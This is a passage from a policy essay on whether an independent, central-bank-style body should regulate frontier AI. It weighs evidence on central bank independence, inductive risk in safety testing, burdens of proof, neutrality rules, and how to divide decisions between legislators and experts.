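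A body like that can be too strict. If the safety work cost 12 and removed a harm of 8, the country would be better off without it, but officials who answered only for harm would still demand it. They might also block a model by mistake after the developer had done the work. If each mistaken block costs the country 10, the average cost per model is 3 plus 10 times the error rate, compared with 8 without the body. The body is then worth having if it wrongly blocks fewer than half of models. If a mistaken block cost 50, that limit would fall to one model in ten.

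Governments don't always give way. But when the Trump administration forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline without an official explanation, other developers learned that it was willing to block a model. They didn't learn what safety work would have prevented the block. Such a threat may frighten companies, but they still don't know what to spend the 3 on.

### Rules that change with each president

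Mukunda's warning about rules that change every four years, or whenever a president responds to campaign contributions or personal favours, is also an argument about commitment. AI companies need enormous capital and plan over many years, so he thinks even bad rules would serve them better than unstable ones. He tells the industry to put its money and political influence behind a strong regulator that politicians cannot easily interfere with, although he believes the Supreme Court has made such an agency almost impossible to build outside the Federal Reserve.

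AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* similarly argues that, for regulators in general, the dispute over independence is really about whether businesses and consumers can rely on predictable rules. Closer White House review of agencies may make policy more consistent across government, but it also makes policy depend more on changing political priorities, which creates uncertainty even when the policies are sound.

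Mukunda is worried about a new government that wants something else, whereas Kydland and Prescott described a government that breaks its promise even though its preferences never change. Gilardi likewise treats these as separate reasons to delegate. The two problems require different bodies. A government that doubts its own resolve needs a body stricter than itself, while a government that fears its successor can appoint people who agree with it completely, as long as they stay in office after it leaves.

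Kydland and Prescott's discussion of patents comes closer to Mukunda's concern. Once somebody has invented something, the public would gain most if everyone could copy it, so a government that decided after each invention whether to protect it would never do so. Inventors who expected this would invent less. A company that has just finished a huge data centre is in a similar position, since it can't move the building if the rules become harsher. Governments may therefore be too soft on finished models and too hard on finished investments, and a predictable regulator could help with both.

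But Mukunda's preference for a bad but stable regime makes more sense for investors than for the public, because a rule that ignores a dangerous ability doesn't protect people from it, however long the rule lasts. AI rules will also have to change often, whoever writes them, because, as Wallsten argues, the most capable models are advancing faster than any institution can describe them. An independent body could promise an AI company consistent reasons and procedures, and advance notice of changes, but not that the tests it faces in 2026 will be the same in 2030.

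### The record of central banks

If the theory is right, countries with more independent central banks should have lower inflation without more unemployment. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found roughly this pattern in sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They combined two earlier indices of legal independence and compared each country's score with its economic results. Countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation, while the level and variability of their growth and unemployment were little different from those of other countries. They therefore seemed to have avoided even the loss of flexibility that Rogoff predicted. But a comparison of sixteen countries cannot separate the effect of central bank independence from the effects of other differences between them.

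Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, studied 21 industrial and 51 developing countries over the four decades from 1950. They scored the law governing each central bank from 0 to 1 on sixteen features, including the governor's term, who could dismiss him and how much the bank could lend to the government. Because practice may differ from the law, they also measured how often each country replaced its governor and surveyed specialists in 23 countries.

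In industrial countries, moving from the bottom to the top of the legal independence scale was associated with inflation about six percentage points lower. No two countries were that far apart. Scores in Cukierman's related data ran from 0.10 for Poland to 0.68 for Switzerland, so the largest realistic effect is a little over half as big. In developing countries, legal independence made no measurable difference, but where governments replaced the central bank governor every two years instead of every ten, money lost about 11 percentage points more of its value each year.

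Some countries don't fit the pattern. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had very high inflation despite better-than-average central bank laws. Japan had one of the weaker laws but low inflation, because its finance ministry, which had great influence over the bank, also strongly opposed inflation. Iceland's central bank governors stayed in office for 33 years on average, yet it had the highest inflation of any industrial country in the sample. A governor may stay that long because nobody can remove him or because he never gives anyone a reason to remove him.

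Cukierman and his colleagues also broke the legal index into parts. Limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect in industrial countries. Rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives made no significant contribution. This matters for the design of an AI body, because a specific ban on what politicians most wanted from the bank may have done more than general protection for the governor.

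### Whether independence caused low inflation

None of this proves that independence lowered inflation. Cukierman and colleagues warn that independence and inflation probably affect each other. When inflation is high, people partly blame the central bank, which then loses authority and finds it harder to resist the finance ministry.

A third factor could also produce both central bank independence and low inflation. Parkin (2012), in *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes*, gives the example of Germany, where the memory of hyperinflation may explain both. Germans might have had low inflation even if the government had run the central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that research may have found the immediate cause of low inflation but missed the underlying one. In the United States, inflation fell substantially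 after the 1970s even though, according to the St. Louis Fed, the Federal Reserve's formal independence had not increased.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Parkin discusses a review by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan of 59 studies containing 384 regressions. They concluded that independence goes with lower inflation, but only 202 of the regressions, or 53%, showed a statistically significant effect in that direction. Their method could not correct for researchers who had tried many versions and reported the ones that worked. Another economist, Thomas Cargill, retested a striking result from 2009 by removing the most independent central banks one at a time. The effect was no longer significant after he removed three.

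Parkin then tried a better test, using 27 advanced economies between 1980 and 2011. Fifteen had made their central banks more independent, five had adopted a public inflation target, and three of these countries had done both. He compared inflation before and after these reforms with inflation in the ten countries that had made neither change.

| Reform | Average inflation before | Average inflation after | Extra fall compared with unreformed countries |
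|---|---|---|---|
| More independent central bank | 6.4% | 2.2% | 1.6 points (not significant) |
| Public inflation target | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 points (significant) |

Most of the fall after independence would probably have happened anyway, because inflation also dropped by 2.6 points in the countries that changed nothing. But greater independence made inflation significantly steadier. The comparison is imperfect because both groups of reformers had further to fall, having started with higher inflation, and the unreformed group includes Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were already independent. An extra fall of 1.6 points would also be valuable if real, and fifteen countries may be too few to show it.

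Still, the success of inflation targets should interest anyone designing an AI body. In those five countries, the government and the central bank agreed on a target, and the bank regularly published its forecasts and explained its decisions, so outsiders could see whether it was doing its job. Parkin concludes that a public target can work very well and doubts that independence is necessary.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) suggests why independence seems to help in some places and not in others. If courts, legislatures and voters already restrain politicians, policy tends to be reasonable and reform can improve little. Politicians under no restraint ignore the reform. Zimbabwe, for example, passed a law in 1995 that gave its central bank its own budget and made low inflation the bank's only objective, but annual inflation had reached an estimated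 89.7 sextillion percent by November 2008.

Independence should therefore help most in countries between these extremes, and the inflation data broadly fit this prediction. Acemoglu and his colleagues could usually distinguish the middle group from the countries with the strongest restraints, but not from those with the weakest. They also caution that governments often reformed the central bank as part of a wider effort to reduce inflation, so the bank reform can't explain all of the improvement.

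They also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect. Colombia and Argentina both made their central banks more independent in the early 1990s. Inflation fell, but government spending rose as a share of the economy. Politicians who could no longer reward their supporters with cheap credit from the central bank seem to have used the budget instead.

The same could happen to an AI regulator. A president who couldn't tell it what to do would still control export licences and government contracts, and the Trump administration had used both against Anthropic by mid-2026. A law that protected the regulator but left those powers intact might only change how a president put pressure on a company.

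### Independent regulators

An AI body with the power to block models would resemble an ordinary regulator more than a central bank, but the evidence on regulators is thinner. Gilardi and Maggetti note that scholars borrowed the idea of formal independence from research on central banks. According to Hanretty and Koop, formal independence produces better policy only if legal protection makes an agency independent in practice, that independence changes its decisions, and the new decisions lead to better results.

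Studies of European regulators disagree about how well legal protection works in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest why a statute might not determine how independently an agency acts. People in an agency form their preferences partly through their dealings with others, so the law influences what they want but doesn't determine it. Engineers who work with AI companies every day may come to share those companies' view of what counts as a serious risk, and rules about dismissal would not prevent that.

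Independence is also hard to measure. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, collected data on 175 agencies around the world and argue that earlier indices had serious flaws. They treat independence as a hidden trait and infer it from the whole pattern of an agency's legal provisions. Parkin similarly criticises central bank indices for adding a point, or an arbitrary fraction of one, for each favourable answer, regardless of how much it matters. An AI body with eight of ten recommended protections would not be 80% independent if one of the two it lacked was protection against a minister overturning its decisions.

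The most relevant result concerns competition authorities, which investigate powerful companies and rule against them by name. Hanretty and Koop (2017), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, compared these authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that formally independent ones scored higher on a broad measure of quality, a statistically significant effect. This is encouraging for supporters of an AI regulator, but independence may not be the cause. A country with a capable civil service may be more likely both to pass a strong statute and to hire good investigators. And if governments grant the most independence where they most need investors to believe them, as Gilardi argues, then strongly protected agencies already differed from the rest when they were created.

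### How well the comparison with central banks fits AI

People who want a "central bank for AI" start from a reasonable comparison with inflation. In both cases, politicians are tempted to accept a risk now for the sake of growth, the costs may come after they have left office, and the work is technical. But central banks have some advantages that an AI body would lack.

The most obvious is a target that anyone can measure. Acemoglu and his colleagues chose to study central banks partly because their goal is much clearer than that of most reforms. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI. Wallsten counts at least four meanings of "AI safety": making systems pursue the goals that people intended, testing models for dangerous abilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to govern the most advanced development. A body could do well at one of these and badly at another, so its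 critics and defenders would both have evidence, and a legislature would struggle to decide whether to replace its leaders.

Central banks did not always have such clear goals. In the 1980s, according to Cukierman and his colleagues, only the West German and Philippine central banks had an unequivocal legal mandate for price stability. Most countries clarified their banks' objectives from the 1990s onwards. So an AI body might not need a perfect target on its first day, but statisticians had been measuring prices long before legislators wrote inflation targets into law.

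Central banks also get feedback fairly quickly. Parkin allowed two years for a reform to affect inflation and one year for it to affect growth. A body that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe may never learn whether it succeeded. Ten years without a catastrophe could mean that its rules worked, that the danger was never great, or that everyone was lucky. In Rogoff's model, society can choose how strict a central banker to appoint because it knows roughly how much harm inflation and lost output do. A legislature choosing the head of an AI body would have to guess at the harm, and a guess that was wrong by a factor of ten could go uncorrected for years.

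Economists also share a theory of how interest rates affect prices. They argue about it constantly, but agree on enough to tell a sensible decision from a foolish one. AI has no equivalent. Wallsten compares the present state of AI governance with nuclear strategy in the late 1940s, before researchers at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere spent about fifteen years developing ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability. He wants an independent institute, with about fourteen scholars and $12 million a year, to develop such ideas for AI before governments base much policy on untested ones. His critics could fairly answer that governments can't wait fifteen years. Central banks also acted on incomplete theory, and Barro and Gordon admitted in 1983 that economists had no very convincing explanation of why inflation was so costly.

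Regulating AI also differs from central banking in two ways that get less attention. A central bank sets one policy for a whole economy, and the millions of people who respond to it can't bargain with the bank. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they can hire lawyers, lobby ministers and threaten to move abroad, so a regulator would face more direct pressure than a central banker usually does. Mistakes in AI regulation are also harder to reverse. A central bank that has cut interest rates too far can raise them next month, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work.

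Among AI risks, the comparison fits hacking best. Testers can count the software flaws a model finds, and security researchers discover within days whether its safeguards hold, as they did with Fable 5. A body overseeing this risk could publish a target, report its results and lose its reputation if it failed. There is no agreed measure, however, of the danger that an AI system escapes human control, and the first clear evidence that a regulator had been too lenient might be a disaster.

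## Value choices inside technical judgements

Even with better measurements, an AI regulator's experts would have to decide which harms to look for, whose losses to count, how much evidence to demand, who must provide it, and how much danger to accept. People with different politics can disagree about these decisions even when they all have the facts right. An expert body free from ministerial control would therefore still make political choices, and it might make some of them without noticing.

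### Which harms count, and whose

Testers mostly find the harms they look for. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen has worked in one of those agencies, as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) covers healthcare, government benefits, rural access, education and worker protections, and a model could pass every test Hassabis proposed and still do harm in all five.

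There are good reasons to start with cyberattacks and biological weapons. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, and no later law could undo it, whereas a legislature can compensate workers who lose their jobs. Hacking ability is also easier to measure than an effect on wages, and senators found it easier to agree about catastrophes than about anything else. But these are reasons for a priority, and toxicologists or engineers have no special authority to set priorities. Somebody who expects to lose her job this year may reasonably care more about that than about a small chance of an epidemic. Ease of measurement is a particularly weak reason, because a harm that is hard to measure can be just as serious.

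Governments also disagree about what the problem is. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) studied policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and found that American officials worried about an "innovation gap", European officials about a "trust deficit" and Chinese officials about a "stability risk". An assessor who shared the American worry would treat a delayed product as a serious problem, while one who shared the European worry would look harder for violations of rights. These differences have a limited effect on policy, though, since Mark and Morison also found that all three governments had moved towards softer regulation after 2024.

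Assessors who agree on the harms may still disagree about whose losses to count. A model that finds software flaws helps a bank with a large security team repair its systems, but it endangers a small hospital that cannot repair its own as fast as attackers learn to break in. If an assessor subtracts the hospital's loss from the bank's gain and reports the difference, she has assumed that the gain can make up for the loss, and the hospital's patients might not agree.

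### How much evidence is enough

Even if everyone agrees on the harms and the victims, experts must still decide when they know enough to call a model safe, and they may be wrong. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965.

The argument that this risk brings values into science is older than the term. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the fact that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We demand much more evidence about the drug because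 a mistake could kill people, and we cannot work out how much more from chemistry.

Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they were willing to set it off. He wanted to know why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the question at all.

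The same evidence can lead to different decisions about an AI model, as a short calculation shows. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, B the loss from blocking a safe model, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cause no loss or harm.

| Decision | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if it is dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
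| Block | B | 0 | (1 − p)B |
| Release | 0 | H | pH |

Blocking has the lower expected loss when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B/(B + H).

If blocking a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 99, the regulator should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model does only 9 units of harm, the threshold is 10%. Two honest experts who have read the same test results may therefore agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous but disagree about whether to release it. The one who puts the harm at 99 expects a loss of 4.95 from releasing the model and 0.95 from blocking it, so she blocks it. Her colleague, who puts the harm at 9, expects a loss of 0.45 from releasing it and 0.95 from blocking it, so he allows it. Further tests would bring them to the same decision only if their shared estimate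 fell below 1% or rose above 10%.

The line also depends on whose harm the expert counts. Suppose the second expert has counted only people in his own country, and an attack would do equal harm abroad. Including foreigners doubles H to 18 and lowers his line from 10% to about 5.3%. He would then block a model with a 7% chance of being dangerous, which he would have released before.

Even the rule of minimising expected loss is open to dispute. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more cautious rule, minimax, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcome of blocking is B and the worst outcome of releasing is H. A regulator who followed minimax would therefore block every model for which H was greater than B, however small the chance of danger. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought this was too cautious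 as a general rule. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise but said nobody had explained when. The same dispute continues between people who think a tiny chance of human extinction should stop a release and people who think that attitude would stop everything.

### Choices in the laboratory

Heather Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), describes a traditional picture of risk regulation in which experts measure the size of a risk, and then politicians and interested parties negotiate over what to do about it. If that picture were accurate, an AI body could measure p and leave B and H to elected politicians. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that values affect the measurement too, using evidence from dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant.

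In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that had received dioxin. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers. A pathologist read the slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings of the same slides produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted, and an article about their work called four votes out of seven a consensus. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules because of the new reading.

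A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer will tend to make dioxin look too dangerous, which imposes unnecessary costs on industry, while one who counts them all as harmless will tend to make it look too safe, which endangers the public. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the higher doses had caused liver damage visible under the microscope, so the pathologists knew which way their doubtful calls would push the result.

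People who grade an AI model's answers face the same difficulty. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 questions about growing a dangerous virus. Ten answers are plainly dangerous, and another 40 contain useful steps along with a mistake that a trained biologist would spot. The testers can report that 1% of the answers were dangerous, or 5%. A minister who sees only the percentage will not know that any answers were doubtful.

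Testers also choose how large a study to run and how strict a statistical standard to apply. Each dose group in the Dow study had about 50 female rats, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Similarly, a model that gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving none in 50 attempts. Larger studies reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so researchers limit the size. For a given study size, a stricter statistical standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, though Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about such figures.

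Technical judgements can depend on background assumptions. Some toxicologists assumed that dioxin was harmless below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrank with the dose but never disappeared. Data from rat studies fitted both views. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

Anthropic made an assumption of this kind when it defended Fable 5 by comparing it with other public models. This is a sensible way to measure the danger one model adds, but if every developer makes the same argument, each model will seem to add almost nothing and nobody will be responsible for the total. Officials could reasonably have measured either the added danger or the total, and they could not have chosen between the two using technical knowledge of Fable.

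In Douglas's account, the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not themselves evidence. An official cannot treat the economy's need for a model as evidence that the model is safe. Values also matter less as evidence improves, and they hardly matter when there is almost no chance of error.

### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. In his example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. That evidence may be good enough for vaccinating a pet monkey but not for vaccinating a child. No single verdict on whether the batch is safe would suit both the vet and the doctor, so Jeffrey thought the laboratory should give them the probability that it is free of active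 virus and let each decide.

This suits AI well because people use the same model in very different ways. A security team testing its own network can accept more risk from a model than a government deciding whether to let everybody use it, so a single verdict of "safe" would be wrong for one of them.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal three years earlier. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and that this hypothesis might also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that Rudner's objection was among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability and the fact that scientists don't normally work this way. Physics textbooks, for example, present the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability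 to each.

Douglas objects on more practical grounds that by the time a scientist calculates a probability, she has already chosen a method, classified doubtful cases and adopted assumptions, and the people who receive her figure cannot undo those choices. Scientists also have authority, so others will act on what they say. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts some criticisms of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks these scientists must make value judgements for practical reasons.

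Brian MacGillivray has defended the ideal of value-free science in risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright concede that his criticisms hold for some versions of the argument against that ideal, but reply that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Jeffrey seems right about the last step. An AI body that reports a probability leaves more of the decision to politicians than one that reports "safe" or "unsafe", and a small error in a probability usually misleads people less than a wrong verdict. But Douglas is right that the probability will depend on earlier choices, and these are likely to matter more for AI than for vaccines. Nguyen and colleagues note that the science of testing frontier models is not settled and that testers do not report the uncertainty in their results. If two competent teams could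 honestly arrive at 1% and 5%, reporting only 3% would hide most of what a politician needs to know.

### The burden of proof and acceptable risk

Safety tests are often inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under a certification system like the one Ro Khanna proposed, a developer would have to show that its model was safe, so an inconclusive test would keep the model off the market. If the government instead had to show that a model was unsafe before blocking it, the developer could release the model after the same test result. The Commerce Department put the burden on Anthropic in June 2026 when it shut off Fable before reviewing the security concerns.

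Neither rule is neutral, because putting the burden of proof on developers favours people who might suffer from a dangerous model, while putting it on the government favours people who would gain from a safe one. The choice also affects how much everyone learns about a model's safety. A developer that must prove its model is safe has a reason to pay for good tests, while one that can release its model unless somebody finds a problem has a reason not to look very hard.

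Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, even if everyone knows how large the risk is. According to Douglas, US regulators have used a lifetime risk of one in a million as the limit for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. Toxicologists can estimate the dose that produces this risk, but their data cannot show that one in a million is a better limit than one in 100,000. AI regulators have no agreed limit like this.

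They would also have to choose between limiting the risk from each model and limiting the total risk from all of them. If a regulator approves 20 models, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them is. Many people would accept a 1% risk from a single model but not an 18% risk from the whole group.

### Neutrality by executive order

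In July 2025 President Trump tried to define political neutrality in AI models by executive order. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

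Some of the complaints behind the order had little to do with party politics. One AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Democrats could object to these factual errors as easily as Republicans.

But the order gives only one example of a dogma, and it is one that Trump's opponents are more likely to defend. It also treats the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. Researchers can produce evidence on how far either explains differences in hiring, for example. A model that described that evidence and its uncertainty fairly would follow the order's truth-seeking principle but might still break its neutrality principle. Trump did not sound neutral himself when he signed the order. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said,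 according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Agency heads apply the principles, and a company that loses a contract for breaking them must pay for its model's removal. A company unsure whether an answer is neutral will therefore worry mainly about what the administration would think of it. This is another case of inductive risk, in which the president sets the penalty for one kind of error.

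Developers who want a politically neutral model cannot avoid choosing a standard of neutrality. If a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, the model could refuse to answer, give each side equal space, report what most economists think or report what most voters think. Each policy is defensible, but none will seem neutral to everyone. Equal space, which seems the fairest, makes the weaker side look better than it is when the evidence on a factual point is lopsided. Whoever tests for neutrality must also choose the questions and decide which of them have a correct answer. Developers can still remove crude slants and treat similar requests from left and right alike.

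Perhaps for this reason, the most workable part of the order is disclosure. It instructs officials to let companies comply by publishing the standing instructions they give a model, its specifications or its test results. Buyers can then see which choices the developer made, whether or not those choices are neutral.

The administration also changed the government's general guidance on AI risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a voluntary framework that helps organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. On the same day as the order, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to the notice now attached to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

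The 2023 framework also reflected values. It said a trustworthy system should be "fair", with harmful biases managed, and told organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they assess risks. Even if a varied team notices more problems, it is easy to see why a Republican would read that instruction as political. Brookings, a think tank, describes Joe Biden's and Trump's positions as opposites. Biden emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination, especially when the government itself uses AI, while Trump described Biden's approach as "toxic" ideology.

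On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework for public comment. The draft is called the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for super intelligence, but keeps the four headings of govern, map, measure and manage. The government can change which harms a framework covers without changing this procedure. Dropping misinformation from the list did not require a finding that it was harmless. NIST's scientists could have had complete freedom over their measurements and still had no say in that decision.

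### Hidden assumptions and disclosed ones

Critics of expert government argue that technical language hides value choices. "The model passed its safety tests" sounds like a report about the model, but it also depends on someone's view of what safety includes and how many failures to allow. Voters who would disagree with that view may not realise it is there. Politicians benefit because they can attribute unpopular decisions to the evidence, and so do experts, because nobody asks them to defend their values. The dioxin pathologists' four-vote "consensus" supports the critics, since the word made a divided panel sound united.

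The critics' case is weaker if they conclude that expert judgements are merely political. The two experts who disagreed about H still agreed that p was 5%, which rules out claims that the model is certainly safe or certainly dangerous. Their agreement also narrows the dispute. At 5%, blocking is the better choice only if releasing a dangerous model would be more than 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Politicians and voters can debate that without understanding how the tests work.

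Experts can help further by giving a range. Suppose they put the probability that a model is dangerous between 2% and 8%. At 2%, blocking the model is worthwhile if a dangerous release would be more than 49 times as bad as a mistaken block. At 8%, the threshold falls to 11.5 times. Someone who thinks a dangerous release is 99 times as bad should block the model anywhere in that range, and someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should release it. Neither needs better evidence to decide. Only people who put the ratio between 11.5 and 49 have a reason to pay for more tests.

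Rudner recommended something close to this. He thought scientists couldn't avoid making value judgements, so he wanted them to be precise about which ones they made and which others they could have made. An AI tester could publish the harms it examined, the number of attempts, the result with doubtful answers counted both ways, and its assumptions about what other models can already do. A reader with different values could then reach a different conclusion from the same tests. Experts will miss some of their own assumptions, particularly those that everyone in the field shares, so it helps if outsiders also read the work.

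The US government has so far published very little of this. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies amid criticism that they had revealed few details of how they test frontier models. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a test for biological weapons risks could help somebody make a weapon. But an agency can say which harms it tests for, how it treats doubtful results and what probability of danger it will accept without explaining how to make one.

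## Dividing decisions between legislators and experts

The usual way to handle value choices is for elected politicians to decide what an expert body should aim at and for the experts to decide how to get there. Many central banks work this way, and economists have precise terms for the split.

### Goals and instruments

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can set the final goals of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady prices matter less than steady output. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue those goals, for instance by setting the interest rate. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its inflation goal. The US Federal Reserve had a good deal of both, since its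 mandate was vague. A bank would have neither if the government ordered it to make the money supply grow at a set rate.

Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to choose their instruments but not their goals, partly because of what they saw in Germany. Lowering inflation reduces output, and somebody must decide how fast to do it. In the early 1980s Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, while the United States lost about 1.8%. Deciding whether lower inflation is worth that loss means judging who should suffer and for how long. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, did not have to justify that judgement to parliament, though many Germans may have agreed with it.

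They also compared 17 industrial countries. Inflation tended to be lower where the law made monetary stability a goal and where the bank controlled its own instruments, while rules about appointments made no significant difference. The estimates are rough because the sample is so small.

More than twenty years later, Debelle concluded in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* that the distinction had held up. He was less comfortable about financial stability, which became a more prominent goal after the 2008 crisis. Few people agreed on what stability would look like, though everyone agreed that 2008 was bad. AI safety is closer to financial stability than to an inflation target.

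### Five tests for delegating a decision

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks whether politicians should hand over a decision at all. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, rejects expertise as a sufficient reason, because experts can advise a minister in public and leave the decision to him. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his full criteria, of which five matter most here:

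- Legislators can state a goal that outsiders can monitor.
- The public's preferences are reasonably stable.
- Politicians have a real commitment problem.
- The tools should work, and experts outside the body can judge its use of them.
- The body will not have to make large choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

Tucker adds that the legislature must be able to oversee the body, and that society must respect its officials enough for them to care about doing the job well.

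He was writing about central banks and financial regulators. Applied to AI, his tests give different answers for different tasks.

| Task | Goal outsiders can monitor | Stable preferences | Commitment problem | Tools that work | No large value choices | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly for hacking, less for loss of control | Mostly | Experts |
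| Setting test standards | Partly | Partly | Some | Partly | Only if someone else picks the harms | Experts, for harms listed in law |
| Fixing an acceptable risk level | No | No | Yes | Experts can only advise | No | Legislature |
| Blocking a release | Yes, given a risk limit | Partly | Yes, severe | Partly | Mostly, given a risk limit | Experts, within the limit |
| Ordering a general pause | No | No | Yes | Unknown | No | Legislature |

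**Measuring dangerous abilities** is the easiest task to justify giving to independent experts. A second laboratory can repeat a test, and people who disagree about what to do with a model can all use an accurate account of its abilities. A minister who has courted the developer may want to delay or suppress a bad result, which is the commitment problem. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's AI testing institute should do this work and never become a regulator, because regulating would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies will probably share more with a tester that cannot punish them, though someone else must then act on the results. If one organisation both tests and regulates, Tucker would give each job its own committee, with most members sitting on only one.

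**Setting test standards** is harder because somebody must choose which harms a standard covers, and engineers have no special authority to do that. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and three other students, proposes an American agency insulated from politics like the Federal Reserve, with an expert board that would judge the social and ethical effects of AI systems before release. The board would include philosophers and civil rights experts, who would improve the discussion but would not give the board the right to settle it for everyone else. A legislature could instead list the harms itself and keep the right to reject a draft standard within, say, 60 days.

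**Fixing an acceptable risk level** is a decision for legislators because it requires a value judgment about how much worse a dangerous release would be than a mistaken block. But legislators would struggle to check whether the regulator had kept to their limit. Suppose they accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe, and a careless regulator allows 1 in 100. The country would still have about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, and the regulator would look successful. So legislators also need goals they can check sooner, such as how long a model's safeguards must hold out against professional attackers.

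**Blocking a release** is the decision on which politicians are most likely to give way, so it has the strongest case for being protected from them. Once the law contains a risk limit, the decision resembles a central bank's choice of interest rate. Tucker might still hesitate, because he would not let an independent agency impose ruinous fines, and a long block could also ruin a small developer. Officials could reduce that danger by telling the developer exactly what would end the block.

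**Ordering a general pause** would shift wealth between companies and power between countries, and it would delay medicines as well as weapons. Tucker leaves tax and social security to elected politicians for similar reasons. The tools for a pause are also doubtful. Wallsten argues that nobody yet knows what, if anything, to govern in AI development, and without that knowledge nobody could say when a pause should end. Experts could still publicly recommend a pause.

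### Britain's fertility regulator

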